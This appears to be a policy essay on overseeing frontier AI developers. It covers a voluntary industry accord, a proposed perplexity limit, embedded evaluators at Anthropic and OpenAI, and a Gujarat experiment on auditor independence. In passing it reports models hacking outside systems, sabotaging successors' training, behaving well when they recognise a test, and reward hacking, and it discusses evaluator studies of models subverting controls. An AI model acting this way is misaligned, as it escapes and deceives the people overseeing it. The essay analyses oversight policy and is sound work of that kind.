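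A board like that would lose some of the protection from politicians in Thomas's proposal, since a government agency would choose who sits on it. It would also lose the cooperation that companies may offer when they have a say in decisions. If the regulator had thousands of member companies, I would expect elected industry seats to add a useful range of views. But with only six, the companies could supply most of the same knowledge through technical committees, without voting on who judges them.

 

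### From a stalled order to a voluntary accord

The administration didn't adopt any of these plans in full. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials circulated a draft order calling for an SRO for companies with state-of-the-art models, but that the order stalled.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord instead. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

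1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behavior during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new legal duties, and the auditors report to the company's own board rather than to a regulator. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. An internal team can't do much if executives are free to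 ignore it, and The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Like FINRA, the accord has industry committees, but it has no supervisor, compulsory membership or penalties. Brookings had argued in July that an AI standard is only a suggestion without enforcement.

A few days later Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune (2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

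Clayton used to chair the SEC, so he has supervised FINRA. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen predicted that Clayton would implicitly approve the six companies' forming an SRO. Nguyen thinks that FINRA owes its legitimacy partly to its thousands of members, and that nobody will trust six companies to define safety for themselves. He would add a second class of members, including government laboratories, public interest groups, and banks and healthcare companies that use frontier models. These members would advise on standards, and could object publicly or go to a government overseer if the companies ignored them.

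Wider membership would bring in those who suffer when a model fails, such as banks, which have good reason to want honest test results. But these members would only advise. They would have much more influence if they could elect some governors or force the board to vote on a standard.

### Perplexity: the companies propose a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began arguing publicly about how to measure AI progress. Their dispute shows why it matters who chooses the measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure, and not to cross the first limit until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI behavior.

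Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token in a test text, so a lower loss means better predictions. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. With natural logarithms, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37 and 47 percent for the correct token. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, or roughly 50 percent.

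The measure is useful to a regulator because it is a single number, developers already track it, and it doesn't depend on guessing in advance which dangerous ability to test for. Developers take the measurement before the later training that shapes a model's behavior, so the model has little opportunity to hide its abilities.

But the two companies' figures are not comparable. Each tests its models on its own private code, and they divide text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one company divides the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.71. The second model would look much closer to the limit although it is no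 better.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures in reply and welcomed the idea of shared measures. But he objected that the loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they reward a model for good results. Results from two OpenAI models support his first point. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of capabilities. A developer could stop just short of the agreed limit, put all its remaining computing power into reinforcement learning, and produce a far more capable model that still complied.

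Kaplan's objections are sound, but they also suit Anthropic, because its models would look closer to a limit if the limit were set on loss per token. OpenAI's proposal also suits OpenAI, because it would leave out the gains from reinforcement learning, on which the company relies heavily. The companies may not have chosen their positions for these reasons, but outsiders can't easily tell because only the companies have the data.

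Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes other measures: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. These relate more directly to the danger both companies describe, AI improving itself without human control. But they depend even more on the company's internal records and definitions, such as what counts as research done by AI.

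A public body could fix some of the problems with perplexity fairly cheaply. It could keep a secret collection of recent text and code, run every developer's model on it, and report the loss per character instead of per token. It could test the finished models separately to measure the gains from reinforcement learning. This would take a small team with access to unreleased models, and the team would have to replace the texts regularly so that no developer could train on them.

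## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Under the White House accord of September 2026, an independent outsider must assess each developer's controls. Anthropic and OpenAI have started using embedded assessors for this, meaning outside evaluators who work inside the company. Some of them see nearly as much as an employee does, which is far more than Britain's AISI or the US testing center normally sees. But they have this access only because the companies agreed to it.

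### Why evaluators want to work inside a company

Outside evaluators used to get a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only its developer is using it, for instance by sabotaging the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's practices, such as whether it monitors every use of the model and how staff respond to alarms. A model may also recognize a test and behave well during it.

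METR tried a lighter arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Four companies shared their most capable internal models and the raw "chains of thought" that these models write while working through a problem. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public details it could disclose.

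### METR's six people at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of outside evaluators. On October 15 Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six people have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Japanese news site reported that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026).

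Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR, a nonprofit funded by donations, raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is about seven times what the US testing center gets in a year, so METR could probably withstand losing Anthropic's goodwill, at least financially.

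Accenture fits the rule less well. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so a finding that discouraged customers could hurt its main business. Anthropic concedes there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see.

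METR doesn't depend on Anthropic for money, but it isn't socially independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it isn't. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

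### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judges the program much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that the program doesn't keep the promise.

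Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the terms of its access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and says this access is not comparable to an employee's. From early December, its staff have six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. They can examine a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, along with selected tests and many transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

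The most serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI's worst known incident, the Hugging Face break-in, happened during testing, so the public could learn least about the setting in which it began. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members can challenge OpenAI's executives, but not to a regulator.

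Apollo Research has more time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or their developer's controls, or those of their successors. The team will examine:

- whether training rewards subversion
- whether tests can bring it out
- whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally
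- whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it

This comes to 24 person-months. The experts Stein and colleagues consulted thought that white-box testing of one model for dangerous abilities and tendencies could take 10 to 100 person-months. The pilot could therefore be a serious study of one or two models, but not of everything OpenAI builds in four months.

The table sets the two best documented arrangements beside the bank examiners to whom Anthropic compares METR's team.

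| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Resident examiners at a large US bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad risk assessments | OpenAI's own alignment tests | The bank's soundness and compliance with the law |
| Access | Close to that of the company's risk assessment team | A handful of models, selected tests and records | All the bank's records and staff, by law |
| Who pays | METR's donors | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | A public agency, in many cases from compulsory bank fees |
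| Who selects the people | METR supplies the team | Transluce, with OpenAI's approval | The agency |
| Publication | METR publishes, after redactions | Transluce publishes, after redactions, but nothing on internal-only models | The agency keeps examination reports confidential |
| How it ends | Anthropic could withdraw access | After six weeks, with a larger assessment intended for early 2027 | The bank can't end it |

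OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay is reasonable while engineers fix a weakness that attackers could use. It is less reasonable if the report comes out after a model's release and its findings would have changed the decision to release it. Transluce can take disputes about redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, but not to anyone outside OpenAI and its foundation.

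### Was the risk from Anthropic's models low?

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report covering its models up to July 15. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Misalignment here means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. METR published its response to the report on October 20.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material the public version left out. They did not yet have employee-like access, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review under the terms then in force, but METR says the company removed nothing and none of the conclusions changed.

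METR thought Anthropic was probably right about the level of risk. An AI model might fail to cause a catastrophe because it isn't capable enough, because safeguards would stop it, or because it wouldn't try to. METR relied mainly on the model's lack of capability and put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

A safety conclusion that relies on models' limited capability may not hold for newer models. The review appeared 14 weeks after the cut-off date, and in that time Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Anyone who wanted to apply METR's conclusion to those models would have had to check whether they were also too weak to do catastrophic harm.

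METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. If Anthropic's tests would catch such a goal 30 percent of the time, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 7 percent. If they would catch it 90 percent of the time, a clean result lowers it to about 1 percent. Readers who don't know how often the tests catch a real problem can't tell how much a clean result lowers the chance.

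The internal version also included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. They led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They did not reverse METR's verdict, which rested on the models' limited abilities rather than on monitoring. But they would matter a great deal for a more capable model, because its safety would depend more on monitoring.

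### What METR couldn't show the public

On November 5 METR published the results of deeper work at Anthropic on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who took part judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast. AP (2026) reported that the comparison was with a year earlier.

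In its public August report, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as substantial but less than twofold. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The published statement was consistent with 1.97, but most readers would have imagined something well below 2. Uncovering this required comparing the two documents, because no test of the model could have revealed it.

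In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been harsher in May, finding that the same section of Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion and objecting, among other things, to a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. These reviews are some evidence against the view that METR is too friendly with Anthropic, though METR has endorsed the company's overall rating twice since August.

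The public can't check how METR reached its November findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research would help its rivals do the same, but a company could also give it for redacting nearly anything it would prefer to keep quiet.

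METR had the right to say when Anthropic removed something and whether a finding depended on the removed material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. This is better than AISI's position, since AISI has published no rule on what developers can remove. But METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they don't have access to it.

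In October Anthropic had a veto and removed nothing, but in November it removed most of the best evidence, probably because METR knew much more by then. Evaluators who learn more of a company's secrets can publish less of their evidence, so the public has to rely more on their judgment.

### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

Embedded assessors also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

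The three researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that OpenAI objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR and that talking to METR was part of the job, the Associated Press reported. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

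Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to inform an evaluator may tell it something the company classifies as secret. To judge whether dismissal was justified, an outsider would need to know what the researchers disclosed, which rules applied at the time, and whether OpenAI had punished similar breaches unrelated to safety.

Whoever is right, an engineer who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs may answer an assessor's questions briefly and volunteer nothing. Boeing's delegates similarly kept quiet, and Congress later protected their direct communication with FAA staff. Employees at AI developers have much patchier protection when they talk to a private evaluator, since California's whistleblower law does not list evaluators among the people they may tell.

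OpenAI's November protocols include a section on discussions with employees. The safest rule would let staff answer any question within an assessor's agreed scope and make the assessor responsible for keeping the answer secret, so that employees would not have to guess which answers might count as a breach of trust. METR agreed to its own pilot at OpenAI about five weeks after the dismissals, so it evidently thought it could still learn something there.

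### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners that American regulators station inside large banks, and Amodei made the same comparison in September. The two groups do some of the same work. Bank examiners read internal documents, attend meetings and get to know the people who take the risks.

METR has far less power than a bank examiner. An examiner can demand any record and question officers under oath, and obstructing an examination is a crime. If examiners find a dangerous practice, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its executives. METR can only make requests and report publicly if Anthropic refuses them. Bad publicity might persuade a company that has just sold shares to the public to comply, but probably not if complying meant cancelling an important model.

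Outside evaluators have less power than bank examiners, but they are more open. Banks and regulators keep examination reports confidential, so depositors learn of a problem only if the agency takes public action. The public learns much more from METR's reports, even with the redactions.

Legal powers also don't stop examiners from starting to think like the people they watch. After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to study why the bank's supervisors had missed so much. Beim and his team interviewed about two dozen people at the bank. Their 2009 report described a culture in which staff deferred to the banks they supervised, feared speaking up, and watered down findings to reach consensus. One supervisor reported seeing capture "set in" within three weeks of starting the job. The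 report remained internal until the commission investigating the crisis released it.

These were public employees with secure salaries and strong legal powers. An embedded assessor faces the same social pressure without those legal powers, and may already have friends at the company. James Kwak's idea of cultural capture, from his chapter in the book Carpenter and Moss edited, fits this danger well because it can happen without anyone offering a bribe or a job.

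Beim recommended hiring independent-minded people who were willing to be disruptive. The New York Fed hired new examiners, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer it assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011. It dismissed her after seven months. Segarra said she was dismissed for refusing to change her finding that Goldman had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest, while the New York Fed said she was dismissed for her performance. A court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding which account was true. Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in excerpts that journalists published in 2014, colleagues urged her to soften the finding.

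Evaluators could reduce this pressure by moving staff between companies every year or two and by having a second team, which has never worked at the company, review each finding. METR's October reviewers were roughly like that second team, since they worked from a document outside Anthropic. They missed what only an insider could see, but they had no colleagues at Anthropic to disappoint.

### A plan for full audits

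The pilots each examine part of what a developer does. In January 2026, before either company had made its pledge, Brundage and colleagues proposed that private auditors examine frontier developers as a whole. Their audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behavior, including models that pursue the wrong goal
- theft of a model or of users' data, or tampering with them
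- social effects, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm

For each kind, auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the computing hardware and how managers make decisions as well as the models, because a model that passes every test may still be dangerous if anyone in the office can remove its safeguards.

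The proposal recommends the first of its four levels of assurance for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's work at Anthropic seems close to the second level in its access to records and staff, though it covers fewer risks. Transluce's pilot has less access than METR's work and covers fewer risks.

An audit result would also carry an expiry condition. If an auditor concluded that a model was safe because it could not do a certain task, the conclusion would lapse once a new version could do it. METR's October verdict needed such a condition because it depended heavily on what the models could not do in July.

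To protect auditors' independence, the proposal calls for standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't switch auditors until it finds a lenient one. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of checking the company's. Companies could correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions. These rules would supplement financial disclosures and cooling-off periods. The proposal also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this kind of change with environmental auditors.

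A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It would be modeled on the board that the U.S. Congress created after Enron to oversee accounting firms, and the government would have the final say over the nonprofit's standards. Without such a body, a developer could truthfully announce that it had passed an independent audit, and no one would know whether the audit was any good.

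The proposal would create a lot of work for organizations like those that helped write it. Three of its authors were at METR, two at Apollo Research and one at Transluce. They may well be right that audits are necessary, but a government should get advice from others before deciding how much private auditing to require.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" claims about loss of control over AI. An auditor needs a claim that can be shown true or false and an accepted way to measure it, and Cotra argues that neither exists for this risk. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra also argues that researchers can't develop safety standards while the evidence is hidden.

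November's redactions therefore did more harm than it seems. They kept the public from checking one conclusion and kept other scientists from learning which measurements had been most informative. An accountant can keep a client's books secret because everyone already agrees on how to add them up, but there is no such agreement yet on how to evaluate AI systems.

### What private auditors can do for a regulator

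Private evaluators can supply the experts whom public agencies struggle to hire. They can pay more, start work without a new law and change their methods as quickly as the models change. METR's November assessment also publicly described evidence that Anthropic holds and doesn't want to publish, and a regulator could use that description immediately. The EU AI Office could use METR's table to demand the underlying documents, as long as it needs them to judge whether Anthropic is complying with the AI Act.

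But private evaluators can't force a reluctant developer to give them access, fine one that misleads them, or protect an employee who tells them the truth. They also shouldn't decide how much risk the public has to accept. METR can estimate that a catastrophe is unlikely, but if one happened, it would also harm people other than the developer, its evaluators and its customers.

A regulator could make up for some of these weaknesses without taking over the testing. It could require every frontier developer to admit an evaluator from an approved list, on standard terms, and bar the developer from ending the arrangement without the regulator's consent. It could also receive the unredacted version of every report and decide for itself whether each redaction was necessary. Brundage and colleagues propose sending full reports to regulators in some cases, while under Transluce's agreement the full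 version stays with OpenAI and its foundation.

Anthropic could take a smaller step under existing law by putting METR's terms into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires it to follow. It would then have to honor those terms or publish the change with a justification, so it could still end the arrangement, but not quietly.

The regulator would still need its own technical staff to read the unredacted reports, notice when an evaluator has become too trusting, and repeat a few of the most important checks. Without such staff, a government that relied on METR would be in much the same position as the FAA was with Boeing, except that METR, unlike Boeing's engineers, doesn't work for the company it is checking.

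## Who chooses and pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but it works there only because Anthropic lets it in. Most auditors in other industries depend even more on the companies they check, which both hire and pay them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on what happens when companies can neither hire nor pay their auditors. The researchers ran it with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India.

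### How plants bought good readings

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court required a yearly outside audit of every plant likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit in three different seasons, measure the pollution in the plant's water and air, and report to the state's pollution board.

The system already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. The board certified audit teams and reviewed them every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify an auditor who filed false reports. A plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

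The readings were unreliable anyway. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Plants paid 24,000 on average, and people in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, auditors probably skipped some measurements and made up the numbers. The board distrusted the reports so much that it barely reviewed them.

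The made-up numbers clustered just below the legal limit, which for particles in smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. At plants under the old system, auditors put 93 percent of particle readings within the limit, and 73 percent between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. When independent teams measured the same plants again, 59 percent of the readings were over the limit and only 19 percent fell in that narrow band. These results don't fit the explanation that plants were cleaning up just enough to comply, or that regulatory capture had led officials to set the limit where most plants could just meet it.

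### What the experiment changed

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. In 2009 and 2010, a random 233 of them followed new rules, while the other 240 stayed on the old system. The new rules had four parts:

- **Random assignment:** the researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Fixed pay from a central pool:** auditors received 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to do the work and make a modest profit. The plants paid nothing, because the researchers had raised the money for the study.
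- **Repeat measurements:** staff from engineering colleges measured a random 20 percent of the readings again, without warning and usually within two weeks.
- **Bonuses for accuracy:** in the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

| | Old system | New rules |
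|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | about 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Firms that worked under both systems, as 15 did in the second year, reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them by lottery than at the plants that had hired them. This suggests that the fall was not simply a result of more honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

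The plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly a reading's typical distance from the average), mostly because wastewater got cleaner. But the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. Those plants risked the heaviest penalties if auditors reported honestly, because the board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70 percent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

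The size of the drop in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reports. Much of the estimated drop comes from a few extremely dirty plants on the old system, and capping the top 1 percent of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment shows only the effect of the whole package, because there were too few plants to test each part separately. There is weaker evidence that the bonuses and the remeasurements each helped. When the bonuses began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with no such jump at the other plants. Something else might have changed at the same time, but the bonuses are the most likely cause. Auditors also seem to have become more accurate at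 old-system plants soon after someone remeasured the pollution at one of their clients.

The study does not isolate the effects of random assignment or pooled payment, the parts that AI reformers most often want to copy. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reform's parts depend on each other. If nobody repeated the measurements, a plant could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen. If plants chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business, even with some repeat measurements. Higher pay without any checks would mostly have enriched the auditors.

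The study ended after two years, so it also can't show whether the gains lasted. The researchers warned that the teams repeating the measurements might eventually collude with auditors. Gujarat's pollution board made random assignment a regular rule in 2015, so officials evidently found it workable, but that doesn't show that the reports stayed accurate. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. A permanent system would need a source of funding, and the experiment did not test a pool funded by the plants.

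### A clearinghouse for AI evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar system for AI. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors against minimum standards, help new auditors enter the market, and assign auditors to developers. Companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the clearinghouse.

Gujarat's experience suggests that accreditation is the least important part of this plan, since the auditors who filed false readings were certified too. Assignment and payment matter more. The proposal calls for neutral assignment but does not require a lottery. A lottery is safer, because a developer can lobby an official who picks each evaluator.

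The plan's main weakness is that the fee is opt-in. In Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, about three in ten plants still filed no report in a given year. Some had closed or had reason to think they were exempt, but the researchers suspected that especially dirty plants under the old system were avoiding audits. If a developer could leave the clearinghouse after a bad report, it would keep much of the power over auditors that Gujarat's plants lost.

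The fee for each audit must also cover the cost of doing it well. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that careful auditors need protection from competitors who undercut them. The writer has a commercial interest in such rules, but Gujarat's prices show the worry is realistic. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would have an independent nonprofit run the fund, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool their money. Evaluators would need good security and a record of finding weaknesses in AI systems.

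### A lottery with six developers

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. Suppose AI has six developers and 12 qualified evaluators, and each developer is randomly assigned two evaluators a year, one to lead the audit and one to recheck it. If three of the 12 are lenient, a developer has a 25 percent chance of drawing a lenient lead evaluator and about a 5 percent chance of drawing two lenient evaluators. If developers chose their own evaluators, any of them could hire a lenient one every year. Under random assignment, an evaluator would also gain little from pleasing a developer, because its chance of drawing that developer again the next year would be one in six, whatever it had reported.

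In practice the lottery would have far fewer names. A team that tests for biological risks may know nothing about a model's internal workings. If only four of the 12 can do white-box tests, and one of those already works for the developer, three are left. A company could easily stay on good terms with all three by offering consulting work to the teams or jobs to their staff. The clearinghouse would have to draw separately for each specialty and bar evaluators from other paid work for the developers. It would then have to pay evaluators enough to live on its assignments alone and to train new evaluators so that the pool grows.

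A new team would also need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in complex industries should stay for more than a year. Two-year terms seem a reasonable compromise for AI. The leader and the rechecker would change in different years, so that one of them always knows the company. A developer should be able to object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest but not veto the draw, as under the EU's rules for outside experts.

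Companies will probably fight to keep their choice of auditor. The US accounting board suggested that public companies change auditors every six or seven years, which would still have let them choose the next one. In 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid such a rule, according to Brookings' *Keeping Corporate Managements Honest*.

### What could replace a repeat measurement?

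Rechecking 20 percent of six developers would mean rechecking about one a year, which is too few to keep the evaluators careful. Rechecking a sample of findings at every developer would be better. If each audit had 50 findings that someone else could check, 20 percent would be ten per developer.

Some of these checks would be easier than in Gujarat, where pollution could change between visits. A developer can keep an exact copy of a model and its filters, so a second team can test the same system. If the lead evaluator reports that a safeguard failed 12 times in 1,000 attempts, and the second team finds 20 failures in another 1,000 attempts of the same kind, the gap could easily be chance. If the second team finds 60, someone has made a serious mistake or hidden something. The second team could also regrade a sample of the first team's transcripts, or repeat a few interviews and compare the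 answers with company records.

Two teams looking for hidden objectives could use the same poor method and agree on the wrong answer. An economic theory by Rahman, which Duflo and colleagues cite, suggests testing inspectors by secretly changing what they measure and seeing whether they report the change. For AI, the clearinghouse could train hidden objectives into some copies of a model, mix them with normal copies, and ask evaluators to find them. If an evaluator found only three out of ten, a clean result from its methods would mean little. Readers lacked this information when METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk.

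Such a test would still give only a rough answer. If an auditor found three of ten planted objectives, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training.

Bonuses would need more care than in Gujarat. If the clearinghouse paid evaluators for agreeing with a second team, an evaluator that found a danger everyone else had missed would lose its bonus. The clearinghouse should pay bonuses only where it knows the right answer, as with planted objectives, and investigate any other disagreements between teams.

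### Can this work without an agreed measure of risk?

Changing who chooses and pays AI evaluators would probably improve their work less than it improved pollution audits in Gujarat. Auditors there knew how to measure pollution but had reasons not to do it honestly, whereas AI evaluators often don't know how to measure the risk. The change would make them more independent but no better at finding a model's hidden objectives. There is also little evidence that today's leading evaluators invent results.

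The reform would help most with questions that have a definite answer, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether its monitoring covers all the models it says it does, and whether its public report matches the private one. On harder questions, an evaluator that didn't need the developer's approval could at least say plainly that it doesn't know.

Regulators also need a limit to enforce, because the dirtiest plants cleaned up only when an honest report was likely to bring a penalty. Until there is an agreed limit for AI risk, a regulator could use the thresholds in a developer's own safety framework. If the developer promises extra safeguards above a certain test score, an evaluator chosen by lottery could measure the score and check for the safeguards. California could already penalize a developer for breaking that promise, though developers would still set the thresholds.

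### Evaluators without security clearances

Some tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons involve classified information, and few private evaluators have the necessary clearances. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centers, which do have them, to test models under the June executive order. It estimates, very roughly, that 15 to 30 evaluations a year would take 38 to 58 staff-years and cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year. That is about one to four staff-years per evaluation, around or below the low end of what Stein and colleagues' experts expected a full set of tests to take, so these tests would have to be fairly narrow.

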